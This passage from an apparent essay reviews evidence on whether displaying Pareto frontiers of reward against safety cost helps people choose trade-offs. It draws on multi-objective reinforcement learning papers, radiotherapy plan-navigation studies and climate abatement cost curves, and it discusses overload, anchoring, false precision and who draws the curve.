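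With all of these measures, an improvement that comes from the optimiser can be mistaken for an effect of the display. Frontier software both finds policies that nothing else beats and lets a person choose among them. Moving from D to B helps everybody, but whether to move from B to C depends on a person's values. A clean experiment would give both groups the same trained policies. One group would see the whole curve, and the other would see a single compliant policy and could ask for a stricter or looser one.

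### What reinforcement learning researchers have tested

Papers that compute frontiers usually assume that seeing the frontier helps people choose. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), for example, says that the decision maker can use the frontier to review all available policies and select a preferred one. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes a tool that solves a control problem for several weightings of its two objectives, simulates the results and shows policymakers a range of likely costs for each option.

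The user studies in this field mostly test whether people understand an agent. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries with a standard video method for three agents: one goal-directed, one short-sighted and one that acted at random. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) ran two studies, with 20 and 21 participants. They rated its summaries of a team of agents' behavior slightly higher for completeness than simpler summaries, but not significantly higher on other qualities. None of these studies shows whether people would choose a better trade-off.

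*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) comes a little closer. It describes a display of the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The paper reports that the display helped people understand and navigate these trade-offs, based on a large online experiment and interviews with experts. This answers only part of the question, because a person can understand a trade-off and still pick a point they later regret.

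The curve may also leave out information the chooser needs. *TREX* (2026) notes that people typically select a policy by its returns, and that existing explanation methods reveal little about the behaviour that produces those returns. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns that policies close together on a frontier can behave very differently, and describes an automatic way to flag such pairs for inspection. For example, the warehouse robot can mix policies B and C from shift to shift or within each shift, and the two mixtures have the same averages but very different numbers of bad shifts.

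### Radiotherapy: who moves the sliders?

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with beams that also pass through healthy organs. A clinic prescribes a dose for the tumour, measured in gray (Gy), and limits the dose to nearby organs, such as the rectum. These limits work much like safety budgets. Traditionally, a planner adjusts the weights on these goals by trial and error until the physician accepts the plan. Newer software computes a set of plans on the frontier and gives the user a slider for each objective. Moving a slider blends the computed plans and immediately updates the displayed dose.

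*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which physicians used the sliders themselves, for 12 brain tumour patients and 10 prostate cancer patients whom Massachusetts General Hospital had already treated. The treating physicians chose a new plan for each patient without seeing the old one, and two weeks later compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

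The treating physicians slightly preferred the old plans. For the brain cases they chose the old plan 6 times and their own new plan 3 times, with 3 ties, and for prostate they chose the old plan 6 times and their own twice, with 2 ties. A second physician, who had not taken part in the planning, preferred the new prostate plans 5 to 3. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooled, the treating physicians' choices were 12 to 5 against their own plans, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The study was too small to settle much, since reliably detecting a true 60:40 preference (with 80% power) would take about 190 comparisons without ties, and even a 70:30 preference would take nearly 50.

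The planners had also made the old plans with frontier software, a commercial version of the same program, so the experiment tested who should navigate the frontier and cannot show whether seeing one helps. Müller and colleagues suggest that the old plans did well because the planners were experienced and knew what their physicians wanted. The physicians had received minimal training with the sliders.

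Physicians made different trade-offs from planners. In the prostate cases, they gave less high-dose radiation to the rectum and bladder and accepted poorer coverage of the margin around the target. In the brain cases, their plans gave a higher maximum dose to the brainstem, and one physician put tumour coverage ahead of a hard limit on brainstem dose. Planners usually respect such limits. Seeing a frontier may not make people more careful with a safety limit, because it also shows them what they could gain by breaking it.

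The time saving is modest. After some practice, physicians needed about 15 minutes for a brain case, roughly 30% less than the 20 to 25 minutes the usual workflow takes. Prostate cases took about 7 minutes with either workflow. The researchers timed the new workflow but estimated the usual one from staff interviews and published averages.

### Comparisons with conventional planning

*Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015) compared frontier software with planning by trial and error. Three novices, who had practised on only five cases, used the frontier software to plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Planners with at least five years' experience made the comparison plans with a conventional program. Two oncologists rated every plan blind on ten questions, giving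 800 ratings.

On general quality, the novices' plans scored 3.6 out of 5 and the experts' plans 3.8, a difference that could easily be chance. When the oncologists compared plans side by side, they preferred the experts' 60% of the time. The novices, who had almost no training, took 43 minutes per plan on average, about a fifth of the roughly 205 minutes for the conventional method, which is again an estimate from the usual workflow. The study had no group of novices using conventional software, so it can't show how much of the novices' quality and speed came from the frontier.

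The novices' plans gave an average of 23.0 Gy to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumour, compared with 28.1 Gy in the experts' plans, and a statistical model predicted a lower risk of dry mouth (18.7% against 27.1%). Yet the oncologists scored the two sets of plans almost identically on salivary gland dose, 4.3 and 4.4. Kierkels and colleagues think this may be because the judges didn't know that a lower dose was possible. If so, blind preference is a poor measure of how well someone used the frontier when the judges haven't seen it themselves.

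Two smaller studies were more favourable. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer* (2013), Wala, Craft and colleagues replanned nine prostate cases with frontier software, and two blinded oncologists each preferred all nine new plans to the approved ones. In *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy* (2011), Craft, Hong and colleagues studied five patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and five with pancreatic cancer. Kierkels and colleagues report that physicians moved along the frontier themselves, that the dose distributions improved, and that planner and oncologist together spent only about 20 minutes on a case.

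These gains could come from better optimisation rather than from seeing the frontier. *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation* (Voet, Dirkx and colleagues, 2013) tested a program that produces one finished plan from a ranked list of goals, with no sliders. In a prospective study of 20 patients with head and neck cancer, clinicians chose the automatic plan for treatment in 97% of cases. In the warehouse example, much of the benefit may likewise come from moving off policies like D.

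Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, combined the two approaches at two British hospitals. The developers worked with each hospital's staff to find the balance they wanted, using sliders on ten past patients. An automatic planner then applied that balance to 20 other patients per hospital. In blind comparisons with plans made by hand at the same hospital, each hospital's reviewers judged its own patients' plans, and together they preferred 31 of the 40 automatic plans. The average dose to the rectum was lower with the automatic plans, by 3.7 Gy at one hospital and 1.8 Gy at the other.

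| Study | Cases | Who chose the point on the frontier | Compared with | Blind preference (frontier plan first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 12 brain, 10 prostate | Treating physicians, per patient | Planners with frontier software | Brain 3 to 6; prostate 2 to 6 and 5 to 3 |
| Kierkels and colleagues | 20 head and neck | Novice planners, per patient | Experienced planners, conventional software | 40% to 60% |
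| Wala and colleagues | 9 prostate | Planners, per patient | Approved plans from another program | 9 to 0, from both judges |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 40 prostate | Developers with staff, once per hospital | Plans made by hand | 31 to 3, with 6 ties |

The two-hospital study contains the best sign that a frontier can improve the choice as well as the optimisation. At the hospital with the larger gain, planners had been shaping the dose tightly around the target at the expense of the rectum. During the slider sessions, the hospital expressed the opposite preference, and its reviewers preferred 18 of the 20 automatic plans. After seeing the results from both hospitals, it changed its manual planning to favour the rectum, and doses to patients' rectums stayed lower. Its practice had apparently drifted from its values, and nobody had noticed until they compared alternatives. The automatic planner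 also improved the plans in other ways, though, so the preference for 18 of 20 doesn't measure the effect of the sliders alone. Wheeler and colleagues recommend comparing per-patient choice with applying one balance to everybody.

They also describe the tradeoffs the sliders showed in terms close to a shadow price. A slightly looser fit around the target may be acceptable if it lowers the average rectum dose by 0.5 Gy but unacceptable if it lowers the dose by only 0.05 Gy.

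### Price curves in climate policy

Governments have used published shadow prices in climate policy for years. A *marginal abatement cost curve* ranks ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions, such as insulation or wind farms, by cost per tonne avoided. Each measure is a block whose width is the tonnes it could avoid and whose height is its cost per tonne. The curve's height at a chosen emissions cut is the cost of the last tonne avoided, which is the shadow price of the emissions limit.

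The Committee on Climate Change, the UK government's statutory adviser, drew on these curves in 2008 to judge which cuts were feasible and affordable when it recommended the first national carbon budgets. The following year, the government began to value emissions in its policy appraisals by the cost of meeting its targets instead of by estimated damage. For sectors outside the European carbon market, its central value for 2020 was £60 a tonne, with a range from £30 to £90.

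Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves: A Call for Caution*, list many weaknesses of these curves. The curves leave out side benefits such as cleaner air and the effects of today's choices on later ones, handle uncertainty poorly, and often don't show their assumptions. Curves built measure by measure can also count the same saving twice. For example, insulating a house reduces what a better boiler can save. Safety budgets have similar problems. A shadow price measured in deliveries leaves out the benefits of a calmer workplace, and the shadow price of one budget depends on the other budgets.

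Kesicki and Ekins argue for keeping the curves as one aid among several. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2014), in *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves and the Optimal Timing of Mitigation Measures*, propose adding how quickly each measure can be put in place. Some expensive measures take decades, so a country that starts with only the cheapest may meet its 2020 target but make its 2050 target too expensive to reach. Because their criticism concerns decisions spread over many years, it matters less for a robot whose budget the warehouse can change by loading another policy, and more where the budget determines which machines to buy.

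Britain's experience shows that officials will use a price curve and that experts will argue about it in public. But it doesn't show that the curve improved the targets, because we can't observe what targets Britain would have set without it.

### Too many objectives

A frontier with one reward and one cost fits on a single graph, but extra objectives make it much harder to read. Osika and colleagues say that trade-offs among as few as three or four objectives can overwhelm people, and that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions. They cite a finding that people can consider only a limited number of dimensions at once, however good the graphics.

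Better graphics don't seem to remove the problem. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (Gao, Nie and Li, 2019) compared six ways of drawing frontiers with up to 15 objectives and found that none gave a comprehensive picture. Plotting every pair of ten objectives takes 45 graphs. When a method reduces all the objectives to two dimensions, the axes lose their meaning, and a reader can't see when one solution beats another. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and did not test them on decision-makers.

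Physicians handled more objectives than this would suggest. In the study by Müller and colleagues, they used about 15 sliders for a brain case and finished in 16 minutes on average. However, they were experts looking at a familiar kind of image, and many of the sliders controlled organs they already knew how to rank. In *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025), the planner set up 15 objectives but used only nine.

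Computation also limits the number of objectives. Wheeler and colleagues computed a plan for every combination of three to five settings per objective, so four objectives required between 81 and 625 plans. They usually considered fewer than five objectives at a time and handled the rest in later rounds. Overload is a serious objection for a chatbot with separate budgets for privacy, medical advice, violence and needless refusals, but a weak one for a robot with one safety budget.

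### Anchoring on the range

A manager shown a curve from 0 to 10 contacts might choose 5 because it is in the middle. The radiotherapy studies contain hints of this kind of *anchoring*, a pull towards whatever number a person sees first. Both hospitals in the study by Wheeler and colleagues could have chosen much lower rectum doses but settled fairly close to their existing practice. The researchers describe this as measured and proportional caution about changing the planning method and the dose pattern at the same time, but anchoring on current practice would lead to the same choices.

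Reference points may also affect where people stop. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, planned treatment for 60 patients with cancer of the upper throat in two ways, with the same planner and physician each time. One method used general dose limits as references, and the other used doses that an automatic planner had achieved for that patient. The patient-specific references reduced the dose to the voice box by 10% and to the swallowing muscles by 8%, while tumour coverage and doses to most other organs hardly changed. These references also shaped the computed frontier, so we can't separate their effect on the person from their effect on the software.

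Some software builds the old practice into the display. The program Howard and colleagues used needs an existing, promising plan and computes the frontier around it. This keeps the display relevant but omits distant alternatives.

Nobody in these studies deliberately varied the displayed range. It would be easy to do this with the warehouse robot by showing half the managers the curve up to 10 contacts and the other half the curve up to 40, where the extra stretch is flat and uninformative. If the second group chose looser budgets, the displayed range would have influenced their choices. Starting every display at zero cost and marking where the curve goes flat might reduce the effect, but this is untested.

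### False precision

Sliders and smooth curves can make a frontier look more exact than it is. Howard and colleagues computed the frontier ten times for one patient with throat cancer, with identical settings. A limit on the dose to part of the swallowing muscles appeared achievable in seven runs and unachievable in three. They suspect the optimiser, which involves chance, caused the difference. A clinician who ran the program once could have given up on an achievable limit. Knowing which limits are achievable is one of the method's main promised benefits, and they concluded that the lack of repeatability undermined its usefulness.

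The displayed point can also differ from what the machine delivers. In the same study, average doses shifted by up to 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by up to 1.8 Gy between the plan on the screen and the final one. For one patient, the shift pushed the dose near the spinal cord over its limit, and the planner had to start again. *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Wong, Leung and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of discrepancy in two commercial programs, using scans from 25 prostate cases.

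This problem is at least as serious in reinforcement learning, because two runs of the same sweep can give different estimates of the reward achievable within a budget. Plotting one line per seed, or bands like those in the infectious disease tool, would show the uncertainty. The studies here don't show whether people choose more sensibly when they see the bands or just ignore them.

### Whoever draws the curve

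Someone decides which costs to measure, which budgets to train and which policies to highlight. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which trains systems for decisions such as hiring, produced more than 30 policies per training run and highlighted ten in each figure. These were the best policy for each objective, then the policies that differed most from one another, with the rest drawn faintly in the background. That rule is reasonable and openly stated, but a different rule would show readers different compromises. A company that prefers a loose budget could choose ten policies that make the strict ones look extreme.

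The two-hospital study shows a milder version. The developers moved the sliders for the hospitals, guided by each hospital's past plans and by discussion with its staff. The blind review by the hospitals' own clinicians was a check on the developers' influence, but it compared the final plan only with the old one, not with other points on the frontier.

A single compliant policy gives its maker even more influence, because the maker has chosen the budget and the reader sees no alternatives. With a curve, the reader can at least ask why it stops at 2 contacts, or who left out the padded robot. The people most exposed to the risk often don't see the graph. Howard and colleagues suggest that frontiers could help oncologists and patients discuss the trade-offs, but add that whether the method leads to better decisions for individual patients "remains to be seen". A warehouse could use frontiers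 in the same way with the staff who work beside the robot.
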